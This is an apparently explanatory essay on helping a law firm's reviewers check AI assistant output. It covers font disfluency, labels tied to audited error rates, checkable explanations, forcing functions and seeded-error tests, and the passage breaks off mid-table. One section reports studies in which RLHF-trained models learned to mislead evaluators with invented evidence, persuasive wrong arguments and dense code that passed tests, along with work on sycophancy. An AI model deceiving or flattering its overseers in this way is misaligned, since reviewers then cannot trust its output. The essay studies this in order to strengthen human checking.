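Some designers have proposed making text harder to read so that people slow down and think. The idea comes largely from a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues, which *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) describes and tests. Forty Princeton students answered three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not the tempting 10. Students who saw the problems in a normal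 font got 1.90 right on average, and those who saw them in a hard-to-read font got 2.45. Alter and colleagues believed that people mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problem, and so thought harder.

Meyer and colleagues combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in total. People averaged 1.43 right answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The 95% interval for the effect ran from 0.06 fewer right answers to 0.05 more, so any benefit is tiny. They also found no benefit among the most able people, or in either the paper or on-screen versions of the test.

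The original result came from one of the three problems. Only 4 of the 20 students who read it in the normal font solved it, although about half of the Princeton students in another sample did. If the 20 had done as well as that sample, the difference between the fonts would not have been significant.

People took slightly longer with the hard-to-read font, 53 seconds instead of 50, but as with Atlassian's polished draft, the extra time did not mean better thinking.

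One of the other tests is closer to reviewing. People are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and they often answer without noticing that it should be Noah. Researchers reported in 2008 that a hard-to-read font helped people notice such errors, but Meyer and Frederick could not reproduce this. They did reproduce a font effect on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they reworded the question.

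Later studies also failed to support the idea. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts, whatever people's skill with numbers. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites an analysis of 25 articles, with 3,135 participants, in which hard-to-read text had no effect on how much people remembered.

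*The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) quotes a recent Harvard Business Review article that still recommends harder-to-read fonts to help people find errors in AI transcripts. Collins also notes that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, failed to reproduce another of the 2007 experiments.

None of this contradicts Atlassian's result. The unpolished draft in that experiment was quicker to read than the polished one, so its advantage can't have come from being hard to read. It may have come from looking unfinished, using plain words, or being shorter. The law firm can get the last two without roughness by asking the assistant for short summaries in plain language.

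### What happens if everything looks rough

Suppose, despite the evidence on fonts, that a rough appearance did make reviewers check more. Say the firm's reviewers check 20% of outputs that look finished and 40% of those that look rough, and that a check always finds the error. In a normal week, the result would depend on which outputs look rough:

| What looks rough | Checks | Errors found (of 100) | Extra checks per extra error found |
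|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 20 | – |
| Everything | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Risk assessments only | 240 | 32 | 3.3 |

Making everything rough doubles both the number of errors reviewers find and the work they do. Half of the extra checks are on dates, which turn up only two errors. If only the risk assessments are rough, reviewers find 12 more errors with 40 more checks.

The firm could get the first result by telling everybody to check twice as much. Uniform roughness, like hedges placed at random, can only make reviewers more suspicious of everything. That may be useful if they are currently far too trusting. Atlassian's experiment doesn't show whether its unpolished draft did more than raise general suspicion, because the lab measured whether reviewers found the planted flaws but not how often they criticised sound parts of the proposal.

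In a highlighting experiment by MIT and Accenture, marking only likely errors and omissions helped people find more of both. Fortune (2024) reports that 140 professionals took part.

Roughness can also make readers less motivated. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, Tietz, Müller and colleagues (2025) had 151 people, nearly all students, read a 2,780-word scientific article in one of three fonts: ordinary black Arial, a smaller grey italic Comic Sans, or an ornate script that was hard to read. The font made no significant difference to how often readers' minds wandered or how many comprehension questions they answered correctly. But average motivation while reading fell from 4.3 out of 6 with Arial to 3.9 with Comic Sans and 3.6 with the script. A reviewer with hundreds of outputs a week has little motivation to lose, and hard-to-read text would probably affect reviewers with poor eyesight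 most.

Hard-to-read text can also affect how people judge the content. *Disfluent presentations lead to the creation of more false memories* cites earlier studies in which people rated information as more difficult or dangerous when the print was poor. A risk assessment in a faint font might therefore make a contract seem riskier than it is.

Someone also has to clean up the rough text before it goes to a client. This takes a lawyer's time unless an AI does it, and then the document is polished again without anyone having checked it.

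Finally, authors can adopt roughness as a style, whatever state the work is in. In Atlassian's experiment, 69% of reviewers thought the author of the labelled draft had put in a lot of effort, compared with 64% for the same draft without the label. So an author gains by writing "Early Draft" on everything, including finished work and work nobody has thought about. An AI can add abbreviations and typing errors to a document as easily as it can remove them. Once every document looks like a draft, reviewers will learn as little from roughness as they now do from polish. Nobody has tested how long a draft label keeps working, since each of Atlassian's reviewers saw only one document.

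### Letting finish follow measured reliability

Polish could become informative again if it depended on how reliable the output is. Chart designers already do something like this. *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (2025) describes a method that makes an uncertain number in a table look blurred. According to research that *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) draws on, people tend to intuitively read more blur or transparency as more uncertainty.

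But blur can also change the message. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* found that blurring the edge of a confidence interval makes the interval look wider, so its designers had to use different shades of grey instead. In a contract, blurring an uncertain date would hide the digits the reviewer has to compare with the original.

The firm should therefore keep all text equally readable and vary the layout and the label. The simplest rule would be that nothing looks ready for a client until a lawyer has checked it. For example:

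| State of the output | How it looks |
|---|---|
| Task type not yet measured on the current version | Plain text, marked "Draft: error rate not yet measured" |
| Risk assessment, unchecked | Plain text, marked "Draft: 60 of 200 past assessments were wrong. Please look for missed risks." |
| Date, unchecked, from a task type with a large enough audit | Ordinary table |
| Any output that a lawyer has checked | The firm's layout for clients, with the lawyer's name and the date |

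In the last row, a document looks finished only after someone has done some work, so a polished look is again a sign of work, as it used to be. The label on risk assessments includes a more specific request than Atlassian's did.

For this to work, the firm's software must use the audit results to set how finished each answer looks. If the assistant chose its own layout, an overconfident answer would look finished. The firm must also measure the error rate for each level of finish, as with confidence bands, and return every task type to the first row when the model changes.

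Within a task type, finish could follow the confidence signal too, but only if that signal ranks answers well.

No experiment has tested varying the polish of AI output with its measured reliability, and doing so may add little to a plain statement of the track record. Guidance about what to check may matter more than either. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a system that picks out the uncertain parts of a long answer, ranks them by priority and suggests what to do about each. In this small study, the 18 participants checked answers more efficiently with the second system and spent their effort on better targets. A label such as "look for missed risks" also directs reviewers to what they should check.

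The label should describe the state of the work, not just say that an AI wrote it. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports another experiment, in which nearly 1,000 office workers judged a hypothetical colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project if they knew the colleague had used AI, although the work was identical. Staff have a reason to remove a label that damages their reputation. A label that only discloses AI use also gives reviewers no information about the error rate for that type of task.

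### When training makes errors convincing

Plain formatting doesn't help if the argument itself is misleading. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train an assistant on people's ratings, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the assistant may learn to produce answers that sound correct even when they aren't.

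Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small open models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. After training, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was hardly more often correct. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, over-reliance rose sharply:

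| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Story questions, judgments of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The trained model invented more plausible evidence than the original model did, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540) but judged them less accurately.

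Many researchers cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll argue that the training was far from ordinary. The software had cut each story so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. About a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

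The critics repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, it learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the other story experiment or the programming experiment.

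*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues defending their setup. They say they hid the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document, and that many companies also cut long texts during training.

The original percentages are therefore poor evidence of what a well-run training process does, but they do show how convincing wrong answers can become when training rewards them as much as right ones. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

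In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a preference for agreement in people's ratings can carry over into a model's behaviour.

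A law firm can create the same incentive on a small scale without training a model. Suppose it compares two prompts for risk assessments by counting how many assessments reviewers accept. With either prompt, 60 of 200 assessments are wrong, and reviewers accept 90% of the right ones. But the second prompt produces more persuasive text, so reviewers accept 65% of its wrong assessments instead of 41%. In total, they accept 165 assessments with the second prompt and 151 with the first. The firm would choose the second, although the only difference is that reviewers accept 14 more wrong assessments. It should choose between prompts, models and layouts by their audited error rates and by how many of the errors reviewers catch.

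## Giving reviewers the means and the reason to check

A reviewer who knows from a label to look for missed risks still has to find them. In *How people check Claude's work* (2026), Anthropic reports interviews with 129 people who had signed up for its courses. Sixty-two of them named something that made Claude's work hard to judge, most often not knowing enough about the subject. Anthropic had expected the most common barrier to be lack of time. About half of the 129 said they checked the work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person. Most of the interviewees were experienced users describing their own habits, so a law firm's staff may well check less.

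A firm can supply some of that outside material along with each answer. What it should supply depends on the task.

### The same aids on two kinds of task

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students, who earned money for each right answer. The first two used visual puzzles made of patterns with one picture missing.

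In the first, 27 students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either written or a map of the parts of the picture that had most affected the AI's answer. Seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy from 37% to 50% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy was almost unchanged at 49%.

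In the second experiment, 100 students each worked on ten hard puzzles. In the third, 80 students each answered ten verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test. Both experiments divided the students into groups of 20 and gave each group a different aid. The AI was always right on six of the ten. The researchers measured how often students agreed with the AI when it was right and how often they chose the right answer when it was wrong.

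| Task and aid | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal logic, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal logic, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
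| Verbal logic, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students without AI got only 25% right, so all of the aids helped a great deal. But differences in recovery between the aids fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and differences in accuracy were far from significant. The groups also saw different AIs, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the explanations and DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, producing the probabilities. The researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each AI, so some of the gap in recovery may come from the puzzles.

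Students didn't make full use of the probabilities either. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was more than 10 points ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer.

On verbal logic, the AI's explanations clearly gave the best accuracy. Even so, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. (The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error.)

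Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because a reader has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less useful on the logic questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about every answer option, so students could compare its case for one answer with its case against the others. The experiments can't separate these reasons, because the task, the AI and the explanations all changed together.

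A firm should therefore choose aids separately for each type of task, by asking what a reviewer would need to see to discover that an answer is wrong.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose the assistant writes, "The risk is high because the liability terms are unusually broad." To check that, the reviewer has to read all the liability terms and decide what is usual. If it writes, "The risk is high because clause 14.2 puts no cap on liability," she can read clause 14.2 and will discover the error if the clause does contain a cap.

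Fok and Weld also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, however the AI explains its output. This is partly true of risk assessment, where the reviewer can quickly confirm that there is no cap but needs legal judgment to decide whether that makes the risk high.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that makes people accept more of both is merely persuasive. ChatGPT-5's explanations of the logic questions did well by this standard. They raised agreement with right answers by 27 points and recovery from wrong ones by 20, compared with showing only the answer.

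Explanations built on evidence seem safer than free-form summaries. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an AI checked factual claims and explained how specific parts of the evidence had affected its verdicts. People followed wrong advice no more often with these explanations than with no explanation, though the paper warns that cherry-picked evidence could still be very persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that giving sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. Readers also took contradictions within an explanation as a sign that something was wrong.

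But readers miss many flaws, especially omissions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI judgment each about whether the behaviour in a scenario was morally acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had one planted flaw:

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Important step left out | 39.4% |
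| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers who noticed a flaw in the system's explanation rated their trust in the system at 1.99 out of 7. Those who missed the flaw rated it at 3.12, about the same as the 3.23 for sound reasoning.

Readers also reported fewer errors when the reasoning used confident wording such as "definitely" (40.5%) than when it used hedges such as "might" (50.4%). These averages appear to include the sound reasoning, so confident wording may just have made readers less suspicious of sound and flawed reasoning alike.

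Moral judgments are a hard test because readers have no document to compare them with. A contract reviewer has one, but she will still find omissions harder to spot than contradictions, which appear on the page. She can notice a missing termination right only if she knows to expect one.

AI checkers have the same weakness, but a better prompt helps. In Park and colleagues' test, six models found 30% to 68% of the omissions. In a further comparison, replacing a general question about errors with a prompt that described the types of error raised the share of omissions caught from 31% to 79%, with false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning in both cases. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, the share caught was 90%, but there were false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

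Layout also affects how well reviewers can check AI output. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people correctly judged whether an AI's reasoning was sound 73.5% of the time when they read it as ordinary text, and 85.6% when they could explore it as a graph. They also found the exact faulty step in 85% of cases with the graph, compared with 66% with text.

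### Why showing the source may not be enough

Putting the contract beside the summary may not solve the problem. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with 306 English speakers. Participants saw an English text beside a version they believed a system had produced by translating the text into Chinese and back. Some saw a version that ChatGPT-4 had written to be easy to read, and others saw one in which a researcher had restored content that ChatGPT-4 had simplified or dropped.

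With simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02 points, although the faithful version again kept much more of the original. On a scale where 1 means that two texts share all their main words, the faithful version scored 0.45 and the readable version 0.14.

Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning people could see the source but their ratings didn't reflect what the translation had kept. This is worrying for contracts, because sentences in the difficult passages averaged 72 words, compared with 15 in the simple stories.

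The evidence has weaknesses. The researchers used only two texts at each level and tested the two versions in different periods. They also asked only about overall quality, so some readers who liked the readable version may have noticed that it left things out. A firm can avoid that ambiguity by asking reviewers whether anything is missing instead of whether the summary is good.

Ranking the evidence can also help reviewers find the right part of the source. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people checked claims by reading sentences from a source. When the strongest evidence came first, they judged 94% of claims correctly, compared with 74% when an AI had selected the sentences without ranking them. They also read an average of 2.5 sentences instead of 3.9.

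*PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that marks evidence on the web page itself. Among 92 users, accuracy rose from 65% to 77% and average checking time fell from 73 to 67 seconds. For evidence in text, though, checking took 70 seconds with or without the extension. A firm that marks passages in contracts should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but not necessarily faster checking.

### Making people think first

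Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can accept an answer. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people seldom study each explanation the AI gives and instead form a general view of how good the AI is.

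The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a note of its confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

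When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people with the ordinary designs followed it, compared with 48% of those with forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% with the ordinary designs and 27% with forcing designs. But people who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the harm.

Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, which is not a significant difference. Because they did so much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. *Justified or Just Convincing?* similarly concludes from several studies that such designs reduce over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate.

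Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the error rate. Suppose forcing adds 19 points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and costs 5 points when it is right. With an error rate of $e$, it helps overall when

$$19e > 5(1-e) \quad\text{or}\quad e > 21\%$$

On work like the firm's risk assessments, where 30% are wrong, forcing extra thought would add about 2 points, but on dates it would subtract more than 4. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so 21% is only a guide. The difference between the two tasks still shows why a firm shouldn't force extra thought on every task.

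Limiting the 30-second wait to risk assessments would also save time. The wait would take an hour and 40 minutes a week, compared with more than eight hours if it applied to all 1,000 weekly outputs. Half of those eight hours would be spent on dates.

People also tend to dislike the designs that work. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong and participants had to choose both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement, forcing significantly improved answers only among those who enjoyed demanding mental work.

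Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later used questions instead of delays. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

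The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, significantly fewer than the "what if" group. But it did not do significantly better than the group with no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit, although people rated the combination as the most helpful.

The paper's statistical adjustment makes the result harder to interpret. In the raw data, people who looked for assumptions judged the plans most accurately. After adjustment for personal traits and task, their estimated accuracy was the lowest, at 33% compared with 52% for people with no questions. The adjusted model also reverses the order of the tasks, making those with planted errors look easier. Both reversals would make sense if the codes for right and wrong judgments had been swapped, but the paper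 doesn't mention this possibility.

The assumptions question at least takes little effort. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and people found this question less demanding than the two exercises combined. A firm could reasonably try it on a small scale.

### Making the check worth doing

People check more when checking is easier and when they gain more from being right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found that over-reliance rose when explanations were harder to understand and fell when a bonus rewarded good work (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). They conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice.

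In the earlier example, where the firm lost 100 minutes to an accepted error, a 20-minute check was worth doing if the assessment had less than an 80% chance of being right. If links to the relevant clauses cut the check to 8 minutes, that threshold rises to 92%. Assessments in the "high" confidence band, 86% of which are right, are then worth checking too.

But the reviewer may not bear the firm's loss. If she loses only 10 minutes to an error, an 8-minute check saves her time on average only when the answer has less than a 20% chance of being right. The 20-minute check would never save her time. Measuring reviewers by how many documents they clear gives them even less reason to check. The firm should count checking as part of the work, give credit for errors found, and tell reviewers about the errors they missed.

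Learning about a missed error can change how people work. Anthropic's interviews included 18 detailed accounts of errors that people had missed, and half of those people said they now worked differently. Some made Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation, and others approved each step of a long task instead of reviewing only at the end.

### An aid for each task type

The firm could combine these aids as follows:

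| Task type | What the reviewer sees | What she has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Date extractions | The date marked in the contract, with the sentence around it and a list of the contract's other dates | Nothing |
| Clause summaries | A link from each statement to its strongest source sentence, and a list of terms such a clause normally covers | Look for each listed term in the contract |
| Risk assessments | The case for each possible rating, in separate steps with quoted clauses | For foreign-law contracts, give her own rating |

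**Dates** should appear with their source passage because a reviewer who sees the right sentence can usually check the date at once. An explanation would only give her more to read, and errors are too rare to justify a forced pause. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a similar system for data from scientific papers. The system shows how closely each extracted value matches the source text and finds the three paragraphs most likely to support it. But a perfect match proves only that the date appears somewhere in the contract, and it might be the signing date instead of the start date. The reviewer therefore also needs the surrounding sentence and the contract's other dates. None of this would reveal an amendment missing from the file.

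**Clause summaries** need links because the reviewer can compare each statement with its source. The links cover only what the summary includes, so she also needs the list of expected terms to find what it leaves out. She should fill in that list from the contract, not the summary. An AI checker could use the same list to flag likely omissions, provided the firm measures its false alarms.

**Risk assessments** are the closest of the three to the verbal logic questions, where explanations worked best. The assistant should argue for each possible rating, as ChatGPT-5 did for each answer option, because 45 of the 60 errors in the audit were ratings that were too low, and the reviewer needs to see the case for a higher one. Setting out the argument in separate steps lets her reject one clause reference without working through a whole page. The comparison is imperfect because two good lawyers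 may rate the same contract differently, while a logic question has one right answer.

Having her rate the risk first takes more time than the other aids, so the firm should use it where errors are most common. In the audit, 53% of foreign-law assessments were wrong, well above the rough 21% line, compared with 20% of domestic-law assessments. If about 60 foreign-law contracts arrive each week and each first rating takes ten minutes, these ratings will take ten hours a week. For domestic contracts, the firm could try the quicker question about what the assessment assumes.

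## Testing whether the design works

The firm has a new display for its risk assessments, with a track record, confidence bands and an argument for each possible rating. To test whether it works, the firm can plant known errors in the assistant's output, give some reviewers the old display and others the new one, and compare what each group accepts.

### Planting the errors

To create a seeded error, someone takes an output that the auditor has found to be right and makes it wrong, for example by changing a rating from "high" to "medium" and rewriting the argument to fit. The firm's software keeps a list of these outputs and stops any that a reviewer accepts from reaching a client.

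Airports have long done something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a system that projects pictures of bombs, guns and knives onto X-ray images of bags. The system gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare, and lets airports measure screeners' performance.

Seeded errors should resemble the assistant's real ones. In the firm's audit, three quarters of the wrong risk assessments rated the risk too low and a fifth would have changed the advice, so the seeded errors should match those proportions.

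If the seeded errors are too obvious, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed. The experts disagreed with 44% of the changed scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off on a five-point scale, and 55% of those that were four points off. The researchers also discarded 8 of their 34 seeded errors because the experts had no clear consensus or the video alone wasn't enough to judge by. A second lawyer should check that each of the firm's seeded errors is really an error and that the contract shows it.

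In clause summaries, the firm should plant omissions as well as false statements, and count the two separately. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that people may also have difficulty noticing omissions.

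### Keeping the error rate realistic

Planting errors can change the behaviour that the firm wants to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters among similar ones, and mixed in extra screens that always contained one of the rare letters. In one experiment, the extra screens raised the share of rare letters that students found on the ordinary screens from 68% to 76%. In another, students looked for both T and O, and extra screens that contained only one of these did not make them better at finding the other.

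The extra screens seem to have worked by making the letters appear more common, not just by giving feedback. If a firm plants many errors, its reviewers may therefore be more careful during the test than afterwards, even if it gives them no feedback.

The mix of known cases can also make people more suspicious. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports a field experiment in which 290 people sorted images of blood cells and competed for prizes. A third of the images had known answers, which people saw after responding. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells among these known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, which had not changed, but raised more false alarms.

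The firm should therefore build its test batches from outputs whose correct answers it knows, and match the error rates the audit found, so that 30% of the risk assessments and 2% of the dates are wrong. The batches can also include real errors from the audit, as long as the reviewers haven't seen them before.

### How many errors the test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of wrong risk assessments with the old display, and the firm wants to detect a rise to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of errors needed for each display is

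$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two catch rates and $\bar p$ is their average. This comes to about 97. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 388.

To contain 97 errors, a batch needs 324 risk assessments at an error rate of 30%, but 4,850 dates at 2%. That many dates is nearly ten weeks of the firm's work for each display, so the firm should test risk assessments first. If it seeds errors among the dates at a higher rate to save time, it should treat the resulting catch rate as an overestimate.

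The calculation assumes that every judgment is independent, but some reviewers are more careful than others, so results from the same reviewer are correlated. If each reviewer judges $m$ errors and that correlation is $\rho$, the firm has to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the 97 errors become 185, which takes 19 reviewers per display. At that correlation, one reviewer can't count for more than ten independent judgments, however many errors she judges, so the firm needs at least ten reviewers per display.

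A smaller firm can have every reviewer use both displays, with half starting on the old one. This keeps differences between reviewers from skewing the comparison, but what reviewers learn from one display may affect how they use the other. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each person only one version to avoid this problem. To account for repeated judgments, they estimated uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related judgments instead of single ones.

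### Assigning reviewers and recording what they do

The firm should assign reviewers to displays at random, separately for junior and senior staff so that neither display gets most of the experienced people. Reviewers using either display should work on the same outputs. The test batches should arrive in the ordinary queue with the usual deadlines, because people may check more in an exercise than when a client is waiting. The firm can tell staff that it sometimes plants errors, but not where.

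For every output, the software should record whether the reviewer accepted, corrected or rejected it, whether she opened the contract, and whether the final answer was right. The final answer matters because a reviewer who replaces one error with another hasn't helped the client. The software can also ask her to estimate the chance that the answer is right, but only on a random tenth of outputs, since asking every time might make her think harder than usual.

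Tests need to record what reviewers believe separately from what they do, because the two can differ. The experts in *EduPanel* rated their agreement with planted errors at 2.73 out of 5 and with correct scores at 3.85, but they revised their own scores about equally often in both cases (21% and 17% of the time). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. Keeping a rating can be the right response to a bad suggestion, since these experts had already scored the videos themselves. But a contract reviewer has no earlier answer to keep, so if she doubts a wrong assessment and does nothing, she passes the error on.

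### What three displays cost

Suppose the firm tests the old display and two new ones on 200 risk assessments, 60 of them wrong. Accepting a wrong assessment costs 9 units and rejecting a correct one costs 1. The "simple cost" column below includes only these two costs.

| Display or policy | Right ones accepted (of 140) | Wrong ones accepted (of 60) | Simple cost | Cost with imperfect replacements |
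|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 126 (90%) | 36 (60%) | 338 | 413 |
| Display that informs | 112 (80%) | 18 (30%) | 190 | 327 |
| Display that only spreads suspicion | 105 (75%) | 30 (50%) | 305 | 423 |
| Accept everything | 140 | 60 | 540 | 540 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 140 | 470 |

The suspicious display has a lower simple cost than the old one (305 against 338), but its reviewers are worse at telling right output from wrong. If accepting counts as high confidence and rejecting as low, reviewers' AUROC is 0.65 with the old display, 0.63 with the suspicious one and 0.75 with the informative one. The suspicious display lowers the cost only because an accepted error costs nine times as much as a needless rejection, so almost any increase in caution reduces the total.

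Rejecting everything costs 140, less than using any of the displays. A firm that compared only the displays would miss this. But the simple cost is calculated as if replacing a wrong assessment were free and lawyers never made mistakes.

The last column gives every rejection the same cost as a handover in the earlier abstention example, which is 2.35 units if lawyers get 15% of the replacements wrong. The informative display now has the lowest cost, and the suspicious display is worse than the old one. The firm should therefore decide on its cost figures before the test.

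### Why trust scores and acceptance rates miss this

The same results look quite different on other measures:

| Measure | Old | Informs | Spreads suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs accepted | 81% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Share of decisions right | 75% | 77% | 67.5% |
| Over-reliance plus under-reliance | 70 points | 50 points | 75 points |

The two new displays have almost the same acceptance rate, and if the firm wanted acceptance to match the assistant's 70% accuracy, it would choose the suspicious one. The share of right decisions understates the benefit of the informative display. It rises by only 2 points, although the simple cost falls by almost half, because it counts an accepted error and a needless rejection as equally bad. Adding over-reliance to under-reliance, as Srinivasan and Thomason do, has the same drawback.

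A trust questionnaire would probably show trust falling with both new displays, since reviewers reject more assessments with each. It can't show whether reviewers doubt the assessments that warrant doubt.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between reported trust and reliance, much higher than the average that Patton and Wickens found. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust level and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between single decisions. Their figures show that people switch to the AI's answer more often when trust is high, but not that a trust score can predict what a reviewer will do with a particular contract.

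### Competing measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found three definitions in their April 2026 survey of 22 studies. Ten studies measure whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice (the traditional view). Ten include only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both (the appropriateness view). The other two measure whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person (the dominance view).

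The survey shows how each view classifies the same case:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
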